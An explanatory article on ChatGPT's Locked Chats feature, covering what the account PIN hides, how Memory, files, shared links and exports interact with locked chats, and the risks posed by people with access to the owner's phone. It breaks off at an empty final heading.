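# Locked Chats in ChatGPT: what the PIN protects and what it leaves open

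## What Locked Chats is and why OpenAI added it

Locked Chats is a privacy feature of ChatGPT that lets people keep chosen conversations behind a four-digit code. OpenAI began releasing it on 20 October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain that locked conversations stay in the user's account but are hidden from regular chat history, search and pinned chats, which are those a user has pinned for quick access.

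The code, which OpenAI calls an account PIN, opens every locked chat in an account, and a person with two accounts has to set up a PIN for each. On supported mobile devices, the owner can use Face ID, Touch ID or the phone's own unlock method instead. According to OpenAI's help page, *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*, the feature is meant to keep sensitive conversations out of view when someone shares a screen or uses a shared device. McNeal (2026), in *ChatGPT's latest feature will keep your chats shielded from prying eyes*, compared the feature to the locked folder in Google Photos.

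Locked Chats is available on the Free plan, the paid personal plans (Go, Plus and Pro) and the plans for organisations (Business, Enterprise and Edu, which is for schools and universities). OpenAI excludes only ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for medical organisations, and gives no reason.

Locked Chats works on the web, in the iOS and Android apps, and in the new desktop app for macOS and Windows. OpenAI has had a Linux desktop app in public preview since August, but its instructions for locking chats on a desktop cover only macOS and Windows. Voice conversations work inside locked chats on the web and on phones, but not in the desktop app. Users can't lock conversations with Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or "local" conversations in Work (ChatGPT's mode for longer tasks).

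OpenAI is releasing Locked Chats gradually, so users on eligible plans may not have it yet. OpenAI gave no completion date in its launch notes. Users who have the feature will see "Lock chat" in the three-dot menu of an eligible conversation.

### What a ChatGPT account holds

By default, ChatGPT saves each conversation and lists it by title in a sidebar. The titles alone can be awkward, since someone glancing at the screen could see that the user has asked what a divorce lawyer costs.

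The account also contains Memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user from past chats and other sources and uses to personalise later answers. It holds files that the user has uploaded or ChatGPT has made, along with settings that govern all this material. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* places the choice about training OpenAI's models under "Data controls" and the Memory settings under "Personalization". A single sign-in gives access to everything in the account, and most people stay signed in on their phones.

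In 2026 OpenAI added features that can bring information the user never typed, such as a test result or an account balance, into a ChatGPT conversation. Its release notes for August to October list a plugin that reads and searches a Mac user's text messages, a Health tab that explains a person's connected medical records, and a Finances section that links to bank accounts and, for some American subscribers, a credit report. Depending on the user's Memory settings, OpenAI may also use information from connected apps to personalise ChatGPT.

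Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, a report for Fortune, cites OpenAI's September figure of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a December Bloomberg report, more than 100 million of them pay, and the weekly total in February was a little over 900 million.

It is harder to say how many of those people discuss private matters. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) that people were turning to AI for "deeply personal questions", and suggested in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that a ChatGPT account may be among the most personally sensitive accounts a person ever has. Neither statement gives a count, and the second comes from a text in which OpenAI argues that conversations with AI deserve the kind of legal protection given to talks with doctors and lawyers.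 OpenAI does have a figure for a narrower group. In September it reported that more than 70% of people using the Health feature let ChatGPT draw on their connected health data without asking permission each time. That shows how freely those users share medical information with ChatGPT, but they had all chosen to connect it in the first place.

### Users asked for a lock first

Users had been asking for something like Locked Chats for at least eighteen months. By April 2025, Safieh had posted *Request* on OpenAI's developer forum, proposing private chats protected by a passcode or Face ID. The example was a family sharing a device or a ChatGPT account, where one person wants to keep a conversation about mental health private. Another poster replied that the family should have separate accounts, since OpenAI's terms forbid sharing one. That is a fair answer for a shared account, but it helps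 less when people share a tablet on which one person's account is open.

By August 2025, Walia had asked for much the same thing in *Add Chat Locking with Password or Code for Privacy*, which mentioned professional settings as well as shared devices.

The 2026 requests focus on a more ordinary situation, lending someone a phone. Geula, in *Feature request*, described handing a phone to a relative, child or colleague who wants to ask ChatGPT a quick question. Another user, who proposed private Projects (folders of related chats) in a post titled *Feature Request*, was happy to lend an unlocked phone but did not want the borrower opening a Project named "Mental Health". The user said explicitly that the concern was not hackers. The borrower has permission to use the phone and ChatGPT, and the owner has already signed in, so the password does not keep the borrower out of the chats. Soheil, in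 *Private Locked Conversations in ChatGPT*, added spouses and coworkers to the possible readers and asked for a dedicated private folder.

ChatGPT already had two partial remedies, which a reply to Geula signed "Sunny" described. Users could archive a chat, which removes it from the main sidebar, or use Temporary Chat, which does not save the conversation to history unless the user chooses to. Sunny conceded that neither was the same as a PIN. *Feature request* (2026), a post of 17 April proposing "Vault Chats", explains why neither suits someone tracking an illness over several months. That person needs the old conversations, so a disappearing chat does not help, and archiving a chat does not lock it.

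In *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*, a user raised a third situation, in which someone else has access to an open session. The user asked OpenAI to lock the entire app after a period of inactivity, arguing that hiding the history would not be enough because that person could still ask ChatGPT what it remembers about the owner.

OpenAI's feature closely resembles the first two groups of requests. It has the separate area, the PIN, the biometric option and the hidden titles, and the conversations stay saved. But it locks individual chats and leaves the rest of the app open. OpenAI did not credit the forum in its launch notes, and a handful of posts is weak evidence of widespread demand (Walia's drew five likes). The posts do show, however, that users had already described in detail the use OpenAI gives for the feature.

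The first public sign that OpenAI was building Locked Chats came on 21 August 2026, when Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) reported unreleased text in version 1.2026.230 of the Android app. Developers often ship a feature's text before they turn the feature on, and reporters can read it by taking apart the app's installation file. The nearly complete text explained that a locked chat would stay locked after each viewing until the owner made it a regular chat again, and it already used the name "Account PIN".

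Android Authority cautioned that such features sometimes never appear, but Locked Chats launched sixty days later, with at least one difference. According to the August text, users would be able to lock any saved chat, but Tronco reported that several kinds, including group chats, were ineligible at launch.

### The other privacy and security controls of 2026

Locked Chats came towards the end of a busy year for this part of ChatGPT. The main additions were these:

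- 30 April: OpenAI announced Advanced Account Security, an optional set of stronger defences against account takeover.
- By 8 June: OpenAI extended Lockdown Mode to more users, as reported in Neowin's *OpenAI is now rolling out Lockdown Mode to more ChatGPT users*. The mode restricts ChatGPT's contact with outside systems, to make it harder for an attacker to extract data. OpenAI had first offered it to organisations, in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Active sessions, a list of the places where an account is signed in, arrived alongside the wider release.
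- 27 August: Temporary Chat gained new controls, including the option to save a conversation after all.
- 21 September: Privacy Center began to reach personal accounts. It gathers explanations of ChatGPT's privacy options and links to the settings, which stay where they were.
- 25 September: security history gave users a record of sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to security settings, with the time, location and device.
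- 20 October: Locked Chats.
- 30 October: the phone apps began to let people stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them, each with its own chats and memory.

Several of these tools are meant to catch or stop an intruder who signs in from somewhere else. They do little about a brother who has borrowed the phone, because he doesn't need to sign in. Nothing new appears in security history, and Active sessions shows only the owner's device. Account switching would let the owner keep private chats in a second account, but the brother can switch too if both accounts stay signed in. Locked Chats is the only control on the list that puts a barrier between him and a saved conversation.

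### Access control and encryption

That barrier is access control, a rule in the software about who may open something. ChatGPT shows a locked chat only after the user enters the correct PIN, but the company running the software can still read the conversation. End-to-end encryption is much stronger because it scrambles data with keys held only on the users' own devices, so the company cannot read it.

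Access control works like a hotel key card. It keeps other guests out of the room, but the hotel's staff have a card that opens the same door. With end-to-end encryption, the company is like hotel staff when a guest has left a locked steel box in the room and taken the only key. The staff can move the box or throw it out, but they can't read the papers inside.

OpenAI states that locking a chat creates neither end-to-end encryption nor "a separate encrypted vault". The PIN could suggest a vault, and so could OpenAI's warning that resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes the locked chats, which resembles losing an encryption key. But a company can delete chats that it is able to read, so the warning is not evidence that OpenAI cannot read a locked chat while it exists.

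End-to-end encryption would also be harder to provide here than in a messaging app. AINews' *Encryption could be coming to ChatGPT, says Sam Altman* explains that a messaging company only carries messages between other people, whereas OpenAI is a party to the conversation. Its model has to process the user's words to answer them. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says the company is developing features to keep users' data private even from its own employees, with exceptions that include some automated monitoring. OpenAI does not describe Locked Chats in those terms.

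According to OpenAI, locking a chat does not encrypt it. Locking also does not change how long OpenAI keeps the conversation on its servers, or the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which controls whether OpenAI may use a person's chats to train its models. ChatGPT still remembers anything it had remembered from the conversation before the user locked it.

Locking a chat does not override safety requirements, legal and compliance obligations, or the policies of a workspace, which is the shared ChatGPT environment of an employer or school. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) state that members can lock a chat on a work or university account, but the organisation's retention rules still apply to it.

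## What changes when a conversation is locked

Locking a conversation puts it behind the PIN, hides its files, and stops ChatGPT from using new messages in it to personalise regular chats. But locking doesn't remove anything that left the conversation earlier, such as a detail ChatGPT remembered or a link the owner shared.

### Locking, opening and unlocking a chat

To lock a conversation, the user opens its three-dot menu, selects "Lock chat" and confirms. The first time, the user also has to create a PIN or link the lock to the face or fingerprint that already unlocks the phone, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Locked Chats feature is useful, but the padlock isn't foolproof*.

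ChatGPT moves a locked conversation to Projects > Locked chats. On a phone, the owner may have to open Explore to find Projects, according to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* suggests using an ordinary project to track the vendors and budget for an event. Anyone holding the device can find such a project's chats in search and open them without a code. The forum user who had a Project named "Mental Health" complained about this. Locked chats appears in the same list as ordinary projects, but ChatGPT asks for the PIN before opening it.

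OpenAI warns that the sidebar may still show the "Locked chats" project while hiding the titles inside it. Someone looking over the owner's shoulder may therefore notice that the owner uses the feature, without seeing what the conversations are about. This is a minor drawback for most people, but it could matter to someone whose partner would demand to know what the locked chats contain.

To read or continue a locked chat, the owner opens the Locked chats project and enters the PIN or uses device unlock. The chat stays out of the regular history until the owner permanently unlocks it, which is OpenAI's term for turning it back into a regular chat.

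Permanently unlocking a chat puts its title back in the sidebar, makes its hidden files reappear, and lets the owner create new shared links. ChatGPT may also begin to use the whole conversation to personalise regular chats. Someone who only wants to reread an old answer can avoid these changes by opening the chat and leaving it locked.

### Ineligible conversations

Users can't lock every conversation. Tronco and OpenAI between them name these exclusions:

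- temporary chats
- archived chats
- group chats
- chats created from shared links
- chats with scheduled tasks, which are jobs that ChatGPT carries out at set times
- chats with meeting recordings
- Codex conversations, including those that run in the cloud
- local Work conversations

Tronco presents the list as incomplete and gives no reasons for the exclusions.

Two of these exclusions look easy to get around. A user can save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular one, or unarchive an archived chat, and should then be able to lock it like any other saved conversation. But once a temporary chat is saved, ChatGPT may draw on it for Memory if Memory is on, and locking the chat even a minute later would not remove anything ChatGPT had remembered in between.

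Users can't lock existing group chats with the PIN. OpenAI began retiring group chats on 9 July 2026, according to *ChatGPT*, its index of help articles, but users can still see their group history.

When someone continues a conversation from a shared link, ChatGPT creates a separate, private chat in their account, which they can't lock. Suppose a man sends his sister a conversation about their father's dementia, and she continues it with her own questions. Only he can lock his chat, even though hers may now be more personal. If she wants the protection, she'll have to start a new conversation and explain the situation again.

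Users can't lock a chat that contains a scheduled task. This affects people who use ChatGPT for regular check-ins, such as someone who has set it to ask about their mood every evening.

### What ChatGPT can remember

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, besides past chats, memory can draw on files, connected apps such as Gmail, custom instructions (standing directions that a user writes), and saved memories. Saved memories are individual details that ChatGPT stores separately from the conversations they came from.

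When Memory is on, ChatGPT can use relevant information from regular Memory in a locked chat. If regular Memory includes the fact that the owner has two children and works nights, ChatGPT can take that into account in a locked chat about divorce. It can also use information from one locked chat in another, so it may take the divorce into account in a locked chat about renting a flat.

ChatGPT does not use messages sent while a chat is locked to personalise regular chats. If a user asks for holiday ideas in a regular chat with family watching, ChatGPT should not bring up anything the user told it only while a chat was locked.

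Locking a chat separates it less completely than project-only memory, a setting OpenAI offers in ordinary projects. With that setting, chats in the project can't use saved memories or conversations from outside it, and outside chats can't refer to the project's conversations. A locked chat keeps new information from getting out, but ChatGPT can still use older information about the user when giving advice there.

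#### Why earlier details can still surface

ChatGPT may already have created a saved memory from a conversation before the owner selects "Lock chat", and that memory is stored separately from the chat. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory created from it, so locking the chat, which leaves it intact, is unlikely to delete the memory.

A regular chat can therefore still reveal a detail from a conversation that is now locked. ChatGPT might mention it unprompted because it seems relevant to a question, or when someone asks what it remembers about the owner. The forum user who wanted a lock on the whole app had worried about someone asking that.

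The owner can look for such details under Settings > Personalization > Memory, where many accounts have a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI warns that this summary may omit details. Owners can correct or delete what they find there. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to something but does not delete the source.

Removing a detail completely is harder. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, but someone who has locked a chat presumably wants to keep it. OpenAI doesn't explain in its Memory guide whether ChatGPT could form the same memory again from messages the owner wrote before locking the chat, or how the owner can review memories that ChatGPT has formed inside locked chats.

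A more drastic remedy, on accounts that have the setting, is to turn off "Reference chat history". OpenAI then schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, while the chats themselves stay. But the owner loses personalisation based on past chats everywhere, and saved memories are not deleted.

ChatGPT may also have got the detail from another source. For example, if the owner has connected Gmail, ChatGPT may be able to learn about an appointment from a clinic's email. ChatGPT sometimes lists its sources under a personalised answer, which can help the owner trace where a detail came from. The list may be incomplete, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether it would include a chat that is now locked.

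#### What permanent unlock does to Memory

The separation ends when the owner permanently unlocks the chat. ChatGPT may then use the full conversation, including everything the owner wrote while it was locked, for regular Memory if the owner's settings and any workspace policies allow it.

If someone unlocks a chat for a few minutes to share it, ChatGPT may save memories from the conversation during that time, and locking the chat again would not delete them. The owner could turn Memory off before unlocking the chat, but OpenAI notes that if the user later turns Memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats that remain in the history. It would be safer to copy the relevant passage out of the locked chat and send that.

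The unreleased text that Android Authority found in August described nearly the same rules. Locked chats would use what ChatGPT remembered from both regular and locked chats, new messages in locked chats would personalise only other locked chats, and locking would not erase earlier memories. But the text that Android Authority published doesn't cover what permanent unlock does to Memory, so a user reading it could reasonably have concluded that anything written in a locked chat would never affect regular chats.

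A smaller difference is that the August text mentioned only a fingerprint as the alternative to the PIN, whereas the released feature also accepts other kinds of device unlock.

### Files

ChatGPT automatically saves many of the files that people upload or create in a chat. They go to an area called Library or, on some accounts, to its replacement, Space, a newer area for files and shared work. Unless ChatGPT handled files from locked chats differently, a scan from one would appear there under its own file name, and anyone could open it.

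When the owner locks a chat, ChatGPT hides the files they uploaded or created in it, including any already saved to Library or Space. The owner can then open those files only from within the locked chat. If the owner permanently unlocks the chat, the files reappear in Library or Space.

Files added to a chat from elsewhere keep their existing access rules when the chat is locked. If someone adds a bank statement already saved in Library to a chat about debt, locking the chat leaves the statement in Library, where anyone using the open account can find it. A document added from Google Drive also stays in Drive, and whoever could open it there still can.

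Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT's Memory may also use files in Library to personalise answers, so the bank statement could influence a regular chat even though the conversation about it is locked.

An owner who wants to hide such a file could upload a new copy directly to the chat and then delete the one in Library. ChatGPT hides files uploaded in the chat, and the new copy should count as one. Where Library has a Trash folder, the deleted file can stay there for up to 30 days, and anyone using the account during that time could restore it. The owner can prevent this by choosing "Delete forever" in Trash.

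It is less clear whether a lock hides pictures made with ChatGPT. OpenAI's Library guide directs users to a separate Images page for these pictures, but mentions only Library and Space when describing what a lock hides. Someone who has generated a revealing picture in a locked chat should check the Images page too.

### Shared links

Locking a chat does not delete any shared link to it, which is a web address that shows a copy of the conversation to anyone who has it. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that people who can open the link can still see what the owner had already shared, but ChatGPT does not add new messages to the shared copy while the chat is locked.

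The effect of that second rule depends on the account. On a personal account, a link shows the conversation as it stood when the owner created or last updated the link, so later messages would not appear automatically even without the lock. In a workspace, a link can include messages that the owner adds after sharing. An employee who shared a chat with colleagues and then continued it might be showing them every new message, and locking the chat stops that. OpenAI doesn't explain whether messages written while the chat is locked would appear at the workspace link after the owner permanently unlocks it.

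Workspace links open only for eligible members of the same workspace. Personal links work for anyone who has the address, including people a recipient forwarded it to. The owner can't restrict a link to particular people or set an expiry date, so a link sent to a friend two years ago may still work.

The link may also expose a file that the lock hides elsewhere, because shared conversations can include supported images and uploaded files. A medical letter could disappear from the owner's Library when the owner locks the chat but remain visible to anyone with the link.

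To cut off access through a shared link, the owner goes to Settings > Data controls, selects "Manage" beside "Shared links", and deletes that link or every link the account has created. If a recipient has already continued the conversation, their copy stays in their own account after the link is deleted. Shared conversations don't show the owner's name by default, but they show any names the owner typed.

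#### Shared conversations in Google's results

Shared links can reach more people than their owners expect. In 2025, people could find shared ChatGPT conversations through Google because OpenAI had offered an option that made them discoverable there. OpenAI ended the option after users complained, according to Tronco. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks* dates the episode to August 2025 and describes it as brief.

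In July 2026, many conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, appeared in Google's search results. Tronco calls them "seemingly private".

OpenAI now states that it does not intend search engines to index shared pages, but that this doesn't make a link private. Its stated intent also doesn't guarantee that shared pages will stay out of search results. If a search engine did list one, locking the original chat would not take the page down, since it stays online until the owner deletes the link or the conversation.

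### Data exports

ChatGPT users can ask for a copy of their data. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, they receive a ZIP file containing their chat history, along with a viewer for searching the conversations in a browser. Self-service export is available on personal plans and in some Edu workspaces.

Locking a chat does not affect exports the owner made earlier. An export is an ordinary copy on the owner's computer, and anyone who can open its folder can read the conversation. People who have exported their history can prevent this by deleting the old files or storing them somewhere secure.

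OpenAI doesn't mention locked chats in its export guide, so it's unclear whether an export made after locking a chat includes it, and whether ChatGPT asks for the PIN first. A personal export also lists shared conversations by title, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether that list includes chats the owner shared and later locked.

Resetting a forgotten PIN deletes every locked chat, so users may want an export as a backup. OpenAI advises users to open an export and check that it contains the conversations they need before they delete anything. The same check is worthwhile before relying on an export to back up locked chats.

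OpenAI says locked chats in Enterprise and Edu workspaces remain in the message logs available through its Compliance Platform, which organisations can use to give authorised people records of members' conversations.

### One conversation over four days

To see the effect of these rules, suppose a teacher has a personal account on the Free plan with Memory turned on.

On Monday, the teacher tells ChatGPT about a new diagnosis of epilepsy and uploads the neurologist's letter. ChatGPT may or may not remember the diagnosis. *Your year with ChatGPT* states that OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks it to, but OpenAI's current Memory guide warns that sensitive information can appear in Memory if a user shares it. If the teacher writes "keep this in mind when I ask about exercise", ChatGPT will probably remember the diagnosis, because that is an explicit request.

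On Tuesday, the teacher creates a shared link that includes the letter and sends it to a sister. The sister can now read Monday's messages, and so can anyone she forwards the link to.

When the teacher locks the chat on Wednesday, its title disappears from the regular history and ChatGPT hides the letter from Library. The link still works, and ChatGPT keeps whatever it has already remembered.

On Thursday, the teacher opens the chat with the PIN and writes that the new medicine is causing low moods and that leaving the job is starting to seem attractive. The chat stays locked throughout.

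The table shows where each piece can appear on Friday.

| | Regular history and Library | Regular chats, through Memory | Other locked chats, through Memory | Tuesday's link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's messages about the diagnosis | No | Yes, if ChatGPT remembered the details before the lock | Yes, if ChatGPT remembered the details | Yes, until the teacher deletes the link |
| The neurologist's letter | No | Details from it, if ChatGPT remembered them before the lock | Details from it, if ChatGPT remembered them | Yes, until the teacher deletes the link |
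| Thursday's messages about moods and work | No | No | Yes, if ChatGPT remembers the details | No |

On Friday the teacher plans a staff outing in a regular chat while a colleague sits beside them. ChatGPT might advise against a venue with flashing lights and give the epilepsy as the reason. It should not mention the low moods or the thought of resigning.

If the teacher permanently unlocks the chat on Saturday, the conversation returns to the regular history and the letter returns to Library. ChatGPT may then use Thursday's messages in regular chats as well, so it could mention the idea of leaving when the teacher asks about next term's lesson plans. The sister's link still shows Tuesday's version unless the teacher updates it.

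The teacher could have avoided most of this by locking the chat sooner. If the teacher had started with a harmless question and locked the chat before mentioning the diagnosis, ChatGPT would not have used the diagnosis to personalise regular chats while the lock was on. The teacher could not have created Tuesday's link without permanently unlocking the chat, and would have had to tell the sister some other way.

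## When someone else has your phone or sees your screen

Locked Chats works best against someone who can see the owner's screen but can't touch it. Someone holding the phone can try to guess the PIN, and someone who knows the phone's passcode may not need the PIN.

### A colleague watching a shared screen

When someone shares a laptop screen in a meeting and opens ChatGPT, colleagues can read the titles of regular chats in the sidebar, but not those of locked chats. At most, they may notice the "Locked chats" project.

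Someone who will present from their laptop in a meeting should lock sensitive chats well beforehand. According to The News International's *ChatGPT Locked Chats* (2026), a locked chat's title can take some time to disappear from search and from other devices running ChatGPT. If the presenter locks a chat on their phone on the way to the meeting, its title might still appear on the laptop.

The titles of locked chats are also visible once the owner has entered the PIN to open the Locked chats project. Selecting "Lock now" hides them again. On a phone, access also ends automatically after one minute outside Locked chats or away from the app, according to The News International. The newspaper gives no time limit for computers, and OpenAI's overview of the feature doesn't mention automatic relocking. Anyone who has read a locked chat on a laptop should assume the project is still open and select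 "Lock now" before sharing the screen.

A regular chat could still bring up something ChatGPT remembered before the owner locked a conversation. Presenters who don't need ChatGPT in the meeting can avoid these risks by sharing a single window instead of the whole screen.

### A friend holding the unlocked phone

A friend who borrows an unlocked phone to ask ChatGPT a question can also scroll through the history, open any regular chat and search for a word such as "doctor". Two-factor authentication protects only the sign-in, so it doesn't prevent this, as a user pointed out in *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*.

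A friend who has your phone can find the Locked chats project, but opening it requires the PIN or device unlock. The friend's face or fingerprint won't work unless you have registered it on the phone. Changing the PIN requires the current one, and resetting it deletes the locked chats. A friend who knows neither the PIN nor the phone's passcode therefore has to guess one of them.

The project may stay open for up to a minute after the owner leaves a locked chat. A friend who takes the phone during that minute could look inside without entering the PIN. The owner can prevent this by tapping "Lock now" before handing over the phone.

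The friend can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about the owner, because the PIN doesn't cover regular Memory. In another post, titled *Feature Request*, a user proposed a PIN that could cover it.

### How easy the PIN is to guess

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If the owner picks one at random, someone who tries ten different codes has a 0.1% chance of guessing it, and someone who tries a hundred has a 1% chance.

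But most people don't pick at random. In *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020) analysed PINs from 1,220 American adults, 851 of whom chose a four-digit PIN and 369 a six-digit one. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, required them to use a smartphone, and told them that the PIN would unlock the phone and protect their data.

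The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows nothing about the owner and tries the most common codes first. For four-digit PINs, they based the order of guesses on 204,432 codes that an iPhone app had collected by 2011. The table compares the results with the odds of guessing a random PIN.

| Number of guesses | Random four-digit PIN | Four-digit PINs people chose | Six-digit PINs people chose |
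|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 16.2% | 13.3% |

Ten guesses were 46 times as likely to succeed against four-digit PINs that people chose as against random ones. Using six digits instead of four made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because people know many memorable four-digit numbers, such as dates, but fall back on codes like 123456 when they need six. OpenAI's choice of four digits may therefore matter less than it seems, as long as ChatGPT limits the number of guesses.

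Markert and colleagues stress that short PINs provide security only when the system also slows or stops repeated guesses. At the time of their study, an iPhone allowed ten guesses over about an hour and a half before disabling itself. Android phones allowed 30 guesses in under eleven minutes, but 100 guesses took almost eleven hours.

OpenAI's overview of Locked Chats doesn't give a limit on wrong PINs, and neither do the reports by Tronco, McNeal and The News International. OpenAI may well have set one without publishing it. If it hasn't, someone could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in a little over four hours, at the roughly 1.5 seconds per code that participants in the PIN study took.

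#### Guessing by someone who knows the owner

Many participants in the study based their PINs on dates, especially birthdays and anniversaries, and others used a favourite number or part of a postcode. A friend or relative has an advantage over the simulated attacker because they probably know most of these details already.

Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson (2012), in *A Birthday Present Every Eleven Wallets?*, estimated that a thief could guess a bank card's PIN for one in every 11 to 18 stolen wallets by using the birth date on the victim's identity documents.

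Someone who watches the owner type the PIN may not have to guess it. Markert and colleagues note that people can also work out a PIN from smudges on the screen. Using a face or fingerprint in front of other people avoids both problems.

#### Choosing a better PIN

iPhones warn users who pick one of 274 common four-digit PINs, but Markert and colleagues found that this list gave little or no protection against an attacker with 100 guesses. When they banned 2,740 PINs instead, the attacker guessed only one of 127 PINs in 100 tries. But the longer list annoyed people, who needed about three attempts on average to find a PIN that was allowed.

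OpenAI's overview doesn't mention a check for easy PINs, so the owner has to avoid them. The simplest way is to pick the digits at random, for example by taking four from a banknote's serial number. The owner should save the PIN in a password manager, since anyone who forgets it could lose every locked chat. It should also differ from the phone's passcode, because someone who knows the passcode will probably try it.

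The exact percentages may not apply to ChatGPT. Participants in the study were choosing a code to unlock a phone, and they were younger on average than the American population. Someone hiding a conversation from a spouse might choose more carefully, or might reuse a familiar code because they fear forgetting a new one.

### A partner who knows the phone's passcode

A partner who knows the phone's passcode may be able to open locked chats without the account PIN. OpenAI says people on supported mobile devices can open them with "Face ID, Touch ID, or your device unlock method". It doesn't mention passcodes specifically, but on most phones the unlock method includes a passcode, PIN or pattern.

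Turning on Face ID or a fingerprint doesn't remove the phone's passcode. Markert and colleagues point out that the phone still accepts it, for instance after a restart or when face recognition fails. If ChatGPT also accepts the phone's passcode as a fallback, a partner who knows it can read every locked chat without the account PIN.

Owners can check this on their own phones by opening the Locked chats project, covering the camera or using an unregistered finger, and seeing whether the phone offers to accept its passcode instead. If it does, it is safest to assume that anyone who knows the passcode can read the locked chats.

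The phone's passcode may also be weaker than the account PIN. In the PIN study, 44% of participants used a four-digit PIN to unlock their phones, either as their main method or as a backup. A carefully chosen account PIN doesn't help much if the phone's passcode is easy to guess, such as the owner's year of birth.

In the launch post McNeal quotes, OpenAI lists only the PIN for unlocking chats on the web and in the desktop app. If that's right, a partner who knows the laptop's password would still need the account PIN there. But locked chats belong to the account, so the same partner could pick up the phone and try its passcode instead.

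An owner who wants to prevent that can change the phone's passcode or sign out of ChatGPT there. Signing out works only if the partner can't sign back in with a saved password. Making the app accept only the account PIN would be easier, but OpenAI's overview doesn't say whether owners can turn off device unlock.

Changing the passcode may not be enough if the partner has already registered a fingerprint. Many phones let anyone who knows the passcode add one, and the phone then treats it like the owner's. When someone registers a new fingerprint, some banking apps stop accepting fingerprints until the customer proves their identity again. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention a similar precaution.

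### How often people look through each other's phones

In an October 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 4,860 American adults, 75% of those in a relationship had given their partner the passcode to their phone (Vogels and Anderson, *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age*, 2020). 34% said they had looked through their partner's phone without the partner's knowledge, including 42% of women and 25% of men.

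People may not admit to snooping when asked directly in a survey, so Marques and colleagues (2016), in *Snooping on Mobile Phones*, used a list experiment with more than a thousand American adults recruited online. Each participant saw a list of activities and reported how many they had done, without revealing which ones. For some participants, the list also included looking through someone else's phone without permission. The difference between the two groups' average totals estimates the share of participants who had done this.

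The researchers estimated that 31% of their participants had snooped in the previous year. When they weighted the results to match the American population, the figure fell to about one in five adults. Young people and smartphone owners were more likely to snoop.

The two studies measured different things, so the similarity between 34% and 31% is partly a coincidence. Pew asked only about partners and set no time limit, while Marques and colleagues asked about anyone's phone over a single year. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither shows how many snoopers would open it. But they suggest that the kind of person OpenAI had in mind, someone nearby who takes a look, is common.

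#### When a partner is abusive

For some people, the person looking through the phone is dangerous. In *"A Stalker's Paradise"*, Freed and colleagues (2018) studied how abusers use technology against their partners. Their 89 participants in New York City were 39 survivors of abuse and 50 professionals who work on such cases, including social workers, lawyers and police officers.

Many of the abusers needed no special technical skill. They used the victim's phone or accounts through the same screens as the victim, often because they owned the device, knew the password or could guess it. The researchers called such a person a "UI-bound adversary", meaning an attacker limited to the ordinary user interface. Because the study was based on interviews, it can show which methods abusers use but not how common each one is.

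Locked Chats could stop an abuser of this kind who picks up an unlocked phone and starts scrolling. The feature offers much less protection when the abuser set up the phone, because they probably know the passcode and may have registered a fingerprint.

### When someone demands the PIN

A PIN protects a conversation only if the user can safely refuse to share the PIN. Freed and colleagues found that some abusers forced their partners to hand over passwords, and a four-digit code is just as easy to demand. Device unlock can make access even easier, since an abuser can press a sleeping person's finger to the sensor.

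The visible Locked chats project makes it harder for the owner to deny keeping anything secret. OpenAI's overview doesn't describe a way to hide the project, or a decoy PIN that opens harmless chats. An owner under pressure could reset the PIN to destroy the conversations before anyone read them, but this would also destroy any record of abuse kept there.

Someone whose partner regularly checks their phone may be safer having sensitive conversations on a device the partner can't reach, such as a trusted friend's computer, and in an account the partner doesn't know about. Suddenly locking chats or changing the passcode could provoke a confrontation.

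### Teenagers and their parents

OpenAI lets a parent link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, but doesn't let the parent read the teenager's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents can set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and turn off features such as voice conversations and image generation. They can also decide whether ChatGPT uses saved memories and whether OpenAI may train its models on the teenager's chats. Training is off by default for linked accounts.

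Parents do receive alerts in limited situations. OpenAI's automated systems look for messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers then checks for signs of acute distress. If the team is concerned, OpenAI contacts the parent by text message, email or push notification. OpenAI also alerts parents if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence. It shares only the information it considers necessary to support the teenager's safety, so alerts don't include a transcript.

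A parent who wants to read the chats therefore has to open them on the teenager's own phone or computer. If the teenager has locked a chat, the parent also needs the PIN. A parent who knows the phone's passcode, like a partner who knows it, may be able to open the locked chat through device unlock instead. This could apply to many families, because some parents let a child have a phone only if the parent knows the passcode.

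OpenAI didn't say in its launch post whether teenagers can use Locked Chats or whether a linked parent can turn the feature off. Even if a parent could, the teenager could get around that by turning off parental controls. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reported when the controls launched that teenagers can do this, although OpenAI notifies the parent when a teenager unlinks the accounts.

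Locking a chat probably doesn't prevent the alerts, since a lock doesn't override OpenAI's safety requirements. But OpenAI's overview doesn't mention parental alerts specifically.

#### The case for letting parents look

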